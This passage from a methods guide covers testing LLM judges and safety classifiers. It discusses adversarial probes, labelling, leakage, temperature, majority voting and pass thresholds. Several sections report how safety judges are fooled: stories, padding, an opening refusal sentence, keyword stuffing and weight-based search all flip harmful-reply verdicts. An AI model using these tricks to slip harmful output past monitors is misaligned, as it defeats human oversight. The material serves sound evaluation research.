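Correcting one judge with "counterfactual probes" raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.71 on news summaries and from 0.46 to 0.60 on short stories. On four other benchmarks the gains were under two percentage points and could be due to chance. These probes may improve a judge, but they have no known correct verdicts, so the corrected judge still has to be tested on cases that do to find out whether it is good enough.

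### Making the edits

Programs can make some edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a good response in one of five ways: dropping the last sentences, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences at the end. The same code works in many languages because it relies only on spaces, sentence breaks, digits and capital letters. Repeating sentences makes the response both longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

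An automatic edit doesn't always change the correct verdict. For example, a shuffled list of side effects may be as good as the original. One workaround is to look for a trend over many cases. *Noise-Response Calibration* adds increasing amounts of noise to a judge's inputs and tests whether its performance falls. Performance fell as expected on text, but it didn't decline significantly on most of the tabular datasets. The method suits people who have few labels, but it can't supply the correct verdict for any single case.

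More realistic probes take more steps to build. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, wanted answers that contradicted their sources in a natural way. A model picked the claim that a question's answer depended on and rewrote every source passage that contained it. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. An automated check then tested whether each alteration met five conditions: it was of a permitted type, it changed the answer, the passages still agreed with each other, no trace of the original value remained, and the new claim contradicted the old one. Of 300 alterations, 275 met all five. Three models then answered the question from the altered passages, and judges compared the answers with the original passages.

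Even so, only about half of the answers repeated the planted error. Others were refusals, pointed out a conflict or did not mention the claim. Labeling every answer as wrong because its source was altered would therefore have been a mistake, so Selvam and Ghosh had a model label each answer individually. However, these labels recorded only whether an answer contained the planted error, while the judges were told to look for any error. People reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged but that had been labeled clean, and found no clear false alarms. Some contained a real error other than the planted one, some had the wrong label and some were unclear. The label for a constructed probe must use exactly the same criterion as the judge.

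### Ways to tempt a judge

A plain error, such as a changed number, tests whether the judge reads carefully. An adversarial probe also gives it a reason to reach the wrong verdict. These are the main kinds:

| Probe | What the tester does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Changed style | Rewrites the answer as a list, a news report or a story | Unchanged |
| Misleading opening | Adds a first sentence that suggests the opposite of what follows | Unchanged |
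| Keyword stuffing | Adds phrases typical of good answers to a bad one | Fail |
| Padding | Adds irrelevant or repeated text | Unchanged, unless the rubric penalises length |
| Partial answer | Removes a part that the rubric requires | Fail, if the cutoff treats omissions as failures |
| Text addressed to the judge | Adds a claim that the answer deserves a pass | Unchanged |
| Unfamiliar source | Takes outputs from models or topics not used in developing the judge | Has to come from people |

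A change of style alone can alter a judge's verdict. Eiras and colleagues used another model to rewrite their 100 replies as bullet points, news reports and stories. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. For ShieldGemma, another safety model, the number rose from 25 to 35, and for WildGuard from 1 to 6. Llama Guard missed no more than before but wrongly flagged three more harmless replies. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

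Padding had larger effects, and it defeated WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 harmful replies with the standard padding and 47 with the longest. Telling the judge that the reply was safe barely affected any of the four, although Eiras and colleagues found a general-purpose judge model more vulnerable to it. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so a tester shouldn't assume that a current model has the same weaknesses.

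#### Misleading openings

Gao took the harmful replies that each judge had caught and added harmless text in four ways, leaving the harmful part unchanged. A single sentence of refusal at the start flipped between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts. For Phi-3.5-mini, 57% of 175 verdicts flipped under at least one of the four additions, compared with 83% of 47 for Qwen2.5-7B and all 16 for Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen figures rest on few cases because those judges had caught few harmful replies.

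The figure for the HarmBench classifier was only 3.4%. But an attacker with access to its weights could search for text that changed its verdicts, and flipped 21 of 30. Testers who use only simple additions may therefore overestimate how well a public model would resist a determined attacker.

Other chat models do better than Gao's three. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 600 replies with nine kinds of added text in *Style Over Substance*. As a baseline, they measured how often each judge changed its verdict on unchanged input. A brief refusal at the start of a reply flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, against a baseline of 0.5%, but only 0.4% of Claude's. Most judges' verdicts barely changed. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone cut the effect to about a tenth, so the weakness depended partly on its prompt.

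#### Keyword stuffing

Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested judges on applying two British financial rules to advertisements for cryptoassets. One rule requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. The benchmark has 100 ordinary cases and 28 adversarial ones, along with paraphrases and borderline cases. To make each adversarial case, a model inserted at least three phrases typical of the opposite verdict.

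The best judge on ordinary cases was gpt-oss:120b, a large open model. Its accuracy under the Consumer Duty fell from 74% on ordinary cases to 27% on stuffed ones, the lowest of any method. Under the other rule, it fell only from 96% to 92%. Sarkar suggests that this rule's standards are too general for an inserted phrase to satisfy.

The 47-point fall is large but based on very few cases. The percentages fit 4 correct out of 15 for the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 for the other rule, and 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 8% to 55%. Methods that compare numerical representations of texts appeared most robust, scoring 67% on the same stuffed cases. That score probably doesn't show resistance to stuffing, because on ordinary cases these methods did no better than a judge that always gives the same verdict.

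The correct verdicts are also open to dispute. Some of the inserted phrases make factual claims, for instance that the client can afford to lose everything. If that is true, the product may be more suitable for that client. Sarkar was the only person to assign labels. A second judge from a different developer often disagreed with the first on these cases (kappa 0.16). This doesn't show, as Sarkar concludes, that the fault lies in the model and not the test set, because two judges can disagree about badly labelled cases as easily as about well labelled ones.

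#### Unfamiliar models, attacks and topics

A judge that works on one model's outputs may fail on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 100 HarmBench requests from four open models under five attack methods, including asking directly. People rated 6,642 replies on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers then ran four safety judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, which had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for every combination of model and attack.

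On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy varied with the topic, the attack and the model, and these effects interacted. On requests without an attack, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model's replies and up to 58% for another's. The same classifier scored 90% on its own validation set in Gao's study. Moving the cutoff between harmful and harmless didn't help much.

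The judges also tended to fail on the same cases. One was right on 59% of replies overall but on only 30% of those that the other three all got wrong. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Schwinn and colleagues have published 971 replies that at most one of the four judged correctly. These make good probes for a new judge, but comparing its score with those of the original four would be unfair, because the way the replies were chosen guarantees that those four score low.

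### Why testers also need ordinary cases

The main objection to adversarial probes is that accuracy on them doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. In the "coin flip" audit, for example, the researchers saved effort by asking people to label only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered 78% of these harmless. The set therefore leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which any reasonable judge gets right, and keeps the harmless replies that one judge had misclassified.

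The audit doesn't show that a safety judge's verdicts are usually no better than chance. If 9,000 of 10,000 replies are plain refusals and the other 1,000 are hard cases like those in the audit, a judge that gets every refusal and half of the hard cases right is 95% accurate overall.

An accuracy of 95% isn't reassuring, because nearly all the replies that determine the result are hard cases. If 220 of the hard cases are truly harmful, as in the audit, the judge flags 110 of them along with 390 harmless ones. The measured success rate is then 5.0%, when the true rate is 2.2%.

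Hard cases can also become more common after the test. Some attacks repeat the same request thousands of times and count as successful if the judge flags any reply. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts, if its errors are independent. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once they corrected for false alarms. Something similar may happen when developers train a model to get favorable verdicts from a judge.

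In general, if a share *h* of the outputs in use resemble the adversarial probes:

overall accuracy = (1 − *h*) × accuracy on ordinary cases + *h* × accuracy on adversarial probes

A judge with 97% accuracy on ordinary cases and 60% on adversarial ones has an overall accuracy of 96% if 2% of cases are adversarial, and 79% if half are. Testers rarely know this share, and it can change. The safest course is to build two sets and report their results separately. A random sample of real outputs estimates the judge's everyday error rates, and the adversarial probes show what could go wrong. The same caution applies to any set deliberately filled with difficult cases, such as the contested database queries that Liu and colleagues used.

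### Having a second person label the cases

Whoever writes a probe knows the intended verdict and may not notice that an edit failed. A second person should therefore label the cases without seeing the intended verdict, the edit or any judge's output. Showing the two halves of a pair separately also helps, because comparing them side by side reveals the edit.

Eiras and colleagues had their rewritten replies labelled again in this way, and the new labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases for each style. This is good evidence that the judges' extra errors came from the style and not from a change in meaning. In Gao's study, two annotators independently labelled 80 replies on which a judge had changed its verdict. They agreed on 75, and a review of the other five found that all 80 were still harmful. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one of the annotators too.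 So when the second label differs from the intended one, the probe's author should recheck the case with the edit in view, since either the author or the second labeller may be wrong.

Edits to long documents need the most attention. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates probes with a language model and lets a person accept, correct or reject each one. The short replies needed no corrections. But when the tool rewrote 16 records of AI agents' actions so that the agent broke a rule, the reviewer corrected 14, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered. When it rewrote records so that the agent followed the rules, only 2 of 16 needed correction.

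Having another model do this review is risky because it can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the wrong labels. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, where native speakers had already said which sentence was better. On the English set, three models that chose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. High agreement was easy to reach because most of the official labels were right. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label most people rejected, while a single person found 47%.

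The models also wrongly rejected good pairs, and these were harder for other models. Among pairs that people supported, ten smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main model reviewer had flagged. Deleting every pair it flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. If the same happens with probes for judges, a model reviewer would remove the cases on which judges fail. Researchers should therefore record the number of deletions and the reasons for them before running any judge.

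### Keeping the probes out of development

Leakage means information about the probes reaches the judge or the people developing it. The most obvious form is an answer in the prompt. Reynolds tested a judge whose prompt described the expected behaviour for each item, and the judge had produced a third of the outputs it graded. Reynolds therefore treats the judge's agreement with the human labels as an upper limit. Even with this help, the judge did little or no better on most kinds of label than one that always gives the same answer.

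Other forms are harder to notice. A developer may use a probe as an example in the grading prompt, or adjust the prompt after seeing one half of a pair. Two probes made from the same source text may end up on different sides of the split between development and testing. To prevent this, testers should divide the source texts before writing the probes, so that all probes made from one text stay on the same side. A judge may also have seen public benchmarks in training. Eiras and colleagues warn that this may be true of three of their four judges, which were released after the dataset.

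Duplicates can make a set look larger than it is. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, an outside annotator labelled 108 answers without knowing the experimental condition behind each. The answers contained only 23 different texts, presumably because many repeated the same refusal. A simple program that searched for refusal phrases matched the annotator on 91 of the 108 answers and 20 of the 23 texts, and the second count better reflects how much evidence there is.

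Programs can catch some leaks. Gulaya searched 546 questions for runs of seven or more words copied from the passages containing the answers and found none, though this search would miss paraphrases. Gulaya also stored a checksum of each finished question set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the code no longer matches, later results are invalid.

Scores on locked probes become less reliable with reuse, even if nobody reads the probes, because testers who see the score after each run can keep changes to the judge that helped only by chance. Suppose ten versions of a judge are all truly 80% accurate, and testers run each on the same 100 probes. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will score about 86% on average, by luck.

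Looking at the judge's errors does more damage to the probes' value as a test. A developer who finds that refusals at the start of a reply mislead the judge can add a line to the prompt about refusals, as Zhou and colleagues did with their instruction to ignore tone. This improves the judge, but the old probes now test a weakness already repaired, and a high score on them is little evidence about the weaknesses that remain. Testers therefore need a working set that they can study as often as they like and a locked set for the final test. After a failed test, they can add the locked set to the working set, and someone has to write new probes from new source texts.

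## Repeating the judge at temperature zero and taking a majority vote

After locking the probes, testers must decide how many times to run the judge on each one. A judge can pass an answer on one call and fail it on the next. Testers usually set the temperature to zero, take the majority verdict of several calls, or do both. These measures make verdicts more repeatable, but they do little to correct verdicts in cases the judge usually gets wrong.

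### What temperature does

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a score to every possible token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. The temperature *T* sets how strongly this choice favors the highest scores:

probability of a token = exp(score / *T*) / (sum of exp(score / *T*) over all tokens)

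Suppose a judge is about to write PASS or FAIL, and PASS has a probability of 60% at temperature 1. That probability rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. The formula is undefined at zero, so software set to zero takes the highest-scoring token every time. If the output is bad, this judge wrongly passes it on 60% of calls at temperature 1 and on every call at zero.

Many judges write an explanation before the verdict. At temperature zero, such a judge picks the most likely token at each step, which produces a single explanation. Explanations that lead to the opposite verdict may each be less likely than this one but together be more common when the judge samples at a higher temperature. The majority verdict at that temperature can therefore differ from the verdict at temperature zero.

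### Why outputs still vary at zero

A judge at temperature zero often gives different replies to the same prompt, though in theory its reply should never change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a program that starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts before adding.

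A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware divides up the sums. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users can't control how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different token scores on different calls. This usually has no effect on the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

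Thinking Machines Lab rejects the explanation, often given, that a model's replies vary at temperature zero because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. It argues that the computations behind those replies rarely depend on which processor finishes first. In its test, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip gave exactly the same numbers.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, can add to the variation. A small difference in routing scores may send a token to another sub-network. Some designs also limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts, so other users' tokens in the same batch may take the available places.

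People who run a model on their own hardware can remove the effect of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The method slows the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's own version. Customers of a hosted model usually don't have this option.

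A provider can also change the model behind a name without telling its users. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, warn that Microsoft's Azure service may switch deployments silently, and say they didn't measure the effect on their results. Several calls made within a few minutes are unlikely to reveal such a change. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge became unavailable partway through.

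### How much variation remains

The variation that remains at temperature zero differs greatly between judges. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several automatic judges five times on the same 50 pairs of radiology reports, using models on their own machines, in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* RadMatch gave identical scores on all five runs for 10% of pairs at temperature 1 and for 82% at zero. At zero, RadFact did so for 88% of pairs and GREEN for 100%. These judges return counts or fractions, which can change slightly without affecting a pass/fail verdict.

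Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, prompted three older models five times each at temperature zero to judge whether answers were true or false. The verdicts were consistent, but the explanations varied.

Sunkavalli compared repeated essay scores at temperatures of 0.7 and zero to measure how much of the variation comes from temperature. The share ranged from 38% to 100% across judges, with one judge becoming fully repeatable at zero. For the mid-priced and expensive models, the share was only 44% to 61%, so roughly half of the variation remained at zero.

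### Whether current models accept the setting

Some leading models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave the setting out, and some values return an error. Users can't turn off reasoning in these models either, and the model determines when and how much it reasons. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature except the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models.

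According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service ignores the temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet. With no error message as a warning, a tester could record "temperature zero" for a setting that had no effect. Testers should check the documentation of both the model and any service they use to reach it.

Other recent models accept a temperature of zero. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, and for GPT-5.5 with reasoning off. For a model that doesn't accept it, repeated calls are the main way to reduce random variation.

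### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a judge has a probability *p* of giving the correct verdict on a case, and each call is independent. A majority of three is correct if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

probability that the majority is correct = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three calls err independently and each is correct with probability *p* = 90%, all three are correct 72.9% of the time and exactly two are correct 24.3% of the time, so the majority is correct 97.2% of the time. If all three calls always return the same verdict, the majority is correct only 90% of the time, because the extra calls add no information. A majority vote therefore improves accuracy less as temperature zero makes the verdicts more consistent.

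More votes strengthen whichever verdict the judge already favors:

| Chance that one call is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The percentages in the first column are for a single case. A judge that is 90% accurate over a set of probes rarely has a 90% chance of being right on each one. Out of 100 probes, it may be right every time on 90 and wrong every time on the other 10, in which case taking more votes won't change its score.

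Most judges fall between these extremes. Here are two invented sets of 100 probes:

| | Ordinary probes | Adversarial probes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge is right on 99% of calls | 80 | 40 |
| Judge is right on 70% of calls | 10 | 20 |
| Judge is right on 30% of calls | 10 | 40 |
| Expected accuracy, one call | 89.2% | 65.6% |
| Expected accuracy, majority of three | 90.0% | 64.3% |
| Limit with unlimited votes | 90% | 60% |

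In the ordinary set, the gain on the 70% probes exactly cancels the loss on the 30% probes, and the small improvement comes from the easy cases. In the adversarial set, the judge is wrong more often than right on 40 probes, so voting lowers its accuracy. Adversarial probes are designed to find this kind of systematic error, so voting is least likely to help there.

### A pass/fail judge that gained almost nothing

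Wang and colleagues' LifeSearch is a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write reports. A judge decides whether each report meets a list of requirements written by experts, with a separate pass or fail for each requirement. To choose the judge, the researchers compared 11 configurations of four models on 402 human-labelled requirements from 20 reports. They ran each configuration three times. Six of the configurations were:

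| Judge | Reasoning | Temperature | Same verdict on all three runs | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 94.5% | 84.00% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0 | 98.0% | 83.50% | 83.33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | Default | 91.3% | 81.43% | 81.84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 94.8% | 81.43% | 81.34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 94.8% | 82.42% | 82.34% |
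| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 99.0% | 75.62% | 75.62% |

Temperature zero made the judges more consistent but no more accurate. The most consistent configuration, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning, was also the least accurate. With reasoning and the default temperature, the same model changed its verdict more often, but its accuracy was almost seven points higher.

Majority voting raised accuracy in four of the 11 configurations, never by more than 0.42 points. It lowered accuracy slightly in four and made no difference in three. With only 402 labels, even the largest change amounts to fewer than two verdicts.

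A vote can only change the result where the calls disagree. If two of three calls are right, their average accuracy on that case is two thirds and the majority scores 1, a gain of one third. If two are wrong, the majority loses one third. So for three votes:

largest possible gain over an average call = share of cases with split votes / 3

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its default temperature gave split votes on 35 of the 402 requirements, so voting could have gained at most 2.9 points. The published percentages imply that the majority was right on 20 of the 35 and wrong on 15, so voting gained only 0.4 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default temperature, the majority was right on 13 of 22 split cases, so both judges' majority verdicts on split cases were only a little better than chance.

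Wang and colleagues used a single call, which seems right for this task. The best configuration judged 84% of requirements correctly, and more calls would have repeated nearly all of its errors.

### Stable scores that are still wrong

Sunkavalli found the same pattern with numerical scores in a pre-registered audit of 12 judges from four providers. The judges graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7.

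The scores became stable with little repetition. Sunkavalli calculated each judge's dependability, roughly the share of the variation in its scores that comes from differences between essays rather than between repeated calls. Nine judges reached the target of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two.

Sunkavalli also measured accuracy on the English essays by comparing each judge's typical error with the typical difference between two trained human raters. The best judge's error was smaller than the human difference on one of four sets of essays (2.63 points against 2.74) and larger on the other three. On one of those three, it was 3.54 points against 1.88.

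Part of the reason is that most judges were consistently too harsh. On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 scored below the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below. Lowering the temperature to zero moved the average score of the judges tested by at most nine points. Repeated calls can't remove this error either, as its place in the formula shows:

mean squared error = systematic error + (variance between calls / number of calls)

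Here "systematic error" is the average squared difference between the score the judge would give after unlimited calls and the human score. Across the panel, the variance between calls was 1,877, or a typical random error of about 43 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical total error of 243 points after three calls. If its random variation was average for the panel, unlimited calls would reduce this error only to about 242 points.

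The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are an imperfect standard. Two trained raters scored each English essay, and every judge was also harsher than these raters on every set.

### Why eight calls helped in another study

Lail and Markham report a much larger benefit. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each query has four responses, only one of them correct. GPT-5.4 scored each response separately from 1 to 10, at temperature 1 and with reasoning turned off. They counted the judge as right only if the correct response scored higher than each of the other three, so a tie for the highest score was an error. Over about 1,730 queries, averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%.

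| | One call | Mean of eight calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct response scores highest | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie for first place | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong response scores highest | 7.9% | 14.0% |

The last row, which follows from the other two, shows that the judge chose a wrong response outright more often after averaging. Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. For example, two responses that both score 8 on one call might average 8.25 and 7.88 over eight calls. The tie rate fell by about 16 points, of which about 10 became correct choices and 6 became wrong ones.

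The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on counting ties as errors. If ties had been broken at random, and every tie was between the correct response and one other, a single call would have scored 81.9% and the mean of eight about 83.8%, a gain of only about two points. Some ties probably involved more responses or left out the correct one, so the gain with random tie-breaking was probably between two and ten points.

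Even a second call raised accuracy to 77.3%. A second pass/fail vote couldn't do this, because it either repeats the first or produces a tie. Three calls raised accuracy to 78.4% and produced about two thirds of the final gain.

The high temperature also left more noise for averaging to remove. At temperature zero, eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, less than half the gain at temperature 1. The improvement at temperature zero confirms that the scores still varied between calls. Lail and Markham didn't test whether the improvement would be as large with reasoning turned on.

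Their result is good evidence for averaging when a judge uses a coarse numerical scale to choose between responses. It is weaker evidence for a judge that returns only pass or fail, for which LifeSearch is the closer comparison. A tester could ask for several scores from 1 to 10, average them and apply a cutoff, but this would be a new judge with its own error rates.

The money for extra calls could also be spent on other improvements. Adding one sentence telling GPT-5.4 what to look for in each kind of task raised its single-call accuracy by 3 points and its cost by about 10%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% accuracy with eight calls and the original prompt, at about a quarter of the cost of eight GPT-5.4 calls.

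### Panels of different judges

Repeated calls to one model share all of its systematic errors. A panel of different models could do better, because one model may catch what another misses. For each of three question sets, Badshah and Sajjad had three models judge 100 answers from each of three systems. In most cases, the panel's majority agreed with the human majority more closely than the individual judges did.

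The panel was still biased toward rejecting answers. Its majority vote accepted fewer answers than the people did in eight of the nine comparisons, and the same number in the ninth. In the comparison with the largest gap, the panel accepted 48% and the people accepted 55%. The panel's models date from 2024 or earlier and had also written the answers, so current panels may behave differently.

The 97.2% figure applies to three judges only if their errors are independent. Suppose each is 90% accurate, but all three misjudge the same 8 probes out of 100, and their other errors are independent. On the remaining 92 probes, each judge is right about 97.8% of the time and the majority is right 99.9% of the time. Overall accuracy is about 91.9%, so most of the expected gain disappears.

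Real judges do share errors, as the four safety judges that Schwinn and colleagues audited did. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays 88 points too low on average, because only one of them was lenient. A panel of all 12 would be more accurate than the harshest judge, but its average score would be further from the human reference than those of the four judges that came within 55 points of it.

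A panel can weight some judges more than others, but learning the weights takes labelled cases. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple ways of combining up to seven judges with a table with a separate entry for every pattern of verdicts. Seven pass/fail judges can produce 128 patterns, and many of these will be rare or missing in a small set of labels. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table became useful in simulated data where the correct answer depended on a particular combination of six judges and there were enough labels to learn it.

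It makes sense to choose panel members by which probes in the working set they misjudge. A second judge that misjudges the same probes as the first adds little, even if its overall accuracy is high. A less accurate judge that gets those probes right may add more, though on a panel of three decided by simple majority, the other two would still outvote it when both are wrong.

### Choosing the number of votes

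Testers can decide how many votes to use by running the judge three times on every probe in the working set and counting the probes on which the verdicts differ. They should make sure each call is fresh, because some software returns stored replies. If 6% of the probes split, a three-vote majority can beat an average single call by at most two percentage points. One call is enough if a gain of that size wouldn't matter, or if the majority is wrong on the split probes about as often as it is right.

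Three votes are worth using if they clearly improve accuracy on the working set, and five or more only if a further trial shows another useful gain. Extra votes don't make up for having too few probes, since three votes on each of 100 probes still test the judge on only 100 cases. Testers should record the voting rule before the final test and use the same rule afterwards, because the judge's error rates change with the number of votes.

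Repeating the judge matters less when only the average over many outputs is needed. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a judge at three temperatures to score how flattering a model's replies were. The variation in scores for the same item grew about tenfold, but the rank correlation between average scores and the intended level of flattery stayed near 0.88. In such a study, it is usually better to spend money on grading more outputs than on repeating calls.

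#### Ties and other voting rules

An odd number of votes prevents ties between pass and fail, but more detailed labels can still tie. Suppose five calls return SAFE, SAFE, MINOR, MINOR and SEVERE. SAFE and MINOR tie, but if MINOR and SEVERE both count as fails, the result is three fails to two passes. Testers should convert each label to pass or fail before counting the votes. If a missing reply leaves an even number of votes and they tie, the verdict should match how the system treats doubtful outputs, such as a fail if it holds them back.

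If wrongful passes do much more harm than wrongful fails, failing an output when at least one of three calls fails it can be better than taking a simple majority. For a bad output that the judge fails on 30% of calls, this raises the chance of catching it from 21.6% under a majority rule to 65.7%. It also causes more false alarms. A good output that the judge wrongly fails on 5% of calls has a 14.3% chance of failing under this rule, compared with 0.7% under a majority.

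#### Replies without a verdict

A judge sometimes returns a reply that the software can't read as a verdict. Lail and Markham allowed up to three attempts if a reply didn't end in a number from 1 to 10. A limit like this is sensible if testers retry only unreadable replies, not valid verdicts they dislike. They should also record the retries, which can be common. On 200 pairs of radiology reports, Huang and colleagues had to retry RadMatch on 52 and use a fallback on 11.

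Some verdicts are missing because the maximum reply length is set too low. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning counts towards that maximum, so the judge can be cut off before it writes any text. Raising the limit fixes this, but a judge with changed settings counts as a new judge.

Other missing verdicts depend on the case. Azure's content filter refused some of Lail and Markham's queries, and the refused queries varied with the prompt. They therefore checked their main results on the 1,710 queries that had worked under all four main prompts, and the accuracies barely changed. Refusals are a greater danger with adversarial probes because many contain harmful text. Testers should treat refusals like "cannot tell" verdicts, giving each the system's default verdict and reporting the number of refusals.

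#### Split votes as a flag for human review

Even when voting doesn't improve accuracy, a split vote can show which verdicts need checking. In the LifeSearch data, the majority verdict of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its default temperature was wrong on 15 of 35 split cases (43%) and 58 of 367 unanimous cases (16%). A person who reviewed only the split cases would look at 9% of the verdicts and could correct 21% of the errors.

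The other 58 errors were unanimous, so this check would miss them. At temperature zero it misses even more, because Gemini 3.1 Pro then split on just 8 cases, which included 5 of its 67 errors. The spread of numerical scores is a similarly weak sign of error. Lail and Markham found that when they picked one wrong and one right judgment at random, the wrong one had the larger spread only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

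Reviewers should check a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones. If they check only the split ones, they will miss the errors that the judge repeats in every vote.

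## Choosing the pass threshold and the number of probes

After testers choose the voting rule, they need to decide how well the judge must do to pass. Many studies require about 90% agreement with trusted labels. Whether that is enough depends on how common failures are and how much error is acceptable in the final result.

### From tolerable error to required accuracy

Suppose a study will report the share of a model's outputs that fail. Written for failures instead of passes, the first section's formula gives the expected figure:

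reported failure rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

The first term counts the bad outputs that the judge catches, and the second counts the good outputs that it wrongly fails. This is what a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would report:

| True failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Reported failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
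| 1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both passing and failing responses. If 10% of responses truly fail, half of the failures it reports are false alarms, and if only 1% fail, more than nine in ten are. A 90% threshold may therefore be adequate when failures are common but far too low when they are rare.

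Testers can calculate the sensitivity and specificity a judge needs from the error they will accept in the measured failure rate. Suppose they expect a failure rate of about 10% and can tolerate an error of two percentage points. The judge overstates the rate most when it catches every failure, so false alarms must add no more than two points. That requires a specificity of at least 1 − 0.02/0.90, or about 98%. The judge understates the rate most when it raises no false alarms, so missed failures must lower the rate by no more than two points. That requires a sensitivity of at least 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%. For a failure rate of 1% and a tolerance of half a point, the minimum specificity is about 99.5% and the minimum sensitivity is 50%.

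A sensitivity of 50% is enough only if the judge is used to estimate a rate. If it is used to block bad outputs, the threshold should be based on how many misses people can accept. In a system that handles 10,000 outputs a month, 1% of them bad, this judge would let 50 bad outputs through each month.

Low sensitivity can also hide a serious problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and estimated its sensitivity at roughly 20%. With no false alarms, such a judge would report a true failure rate of 10% as 2%. In one batch, the judge in the study reported no failures, which is very weak evidence about the true rate. The 20% is approximate because it is the share of failure patterns the judge caught, not the share of individual failures.

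These minimums are strict because they assume that the two kinds of error don't offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue, and chose its judge by the net error in that rate, so opposite errors could cancel out. The judge made 24 errors, but 8 were in one direction and 16 in the other, so the rate was only four points too low.

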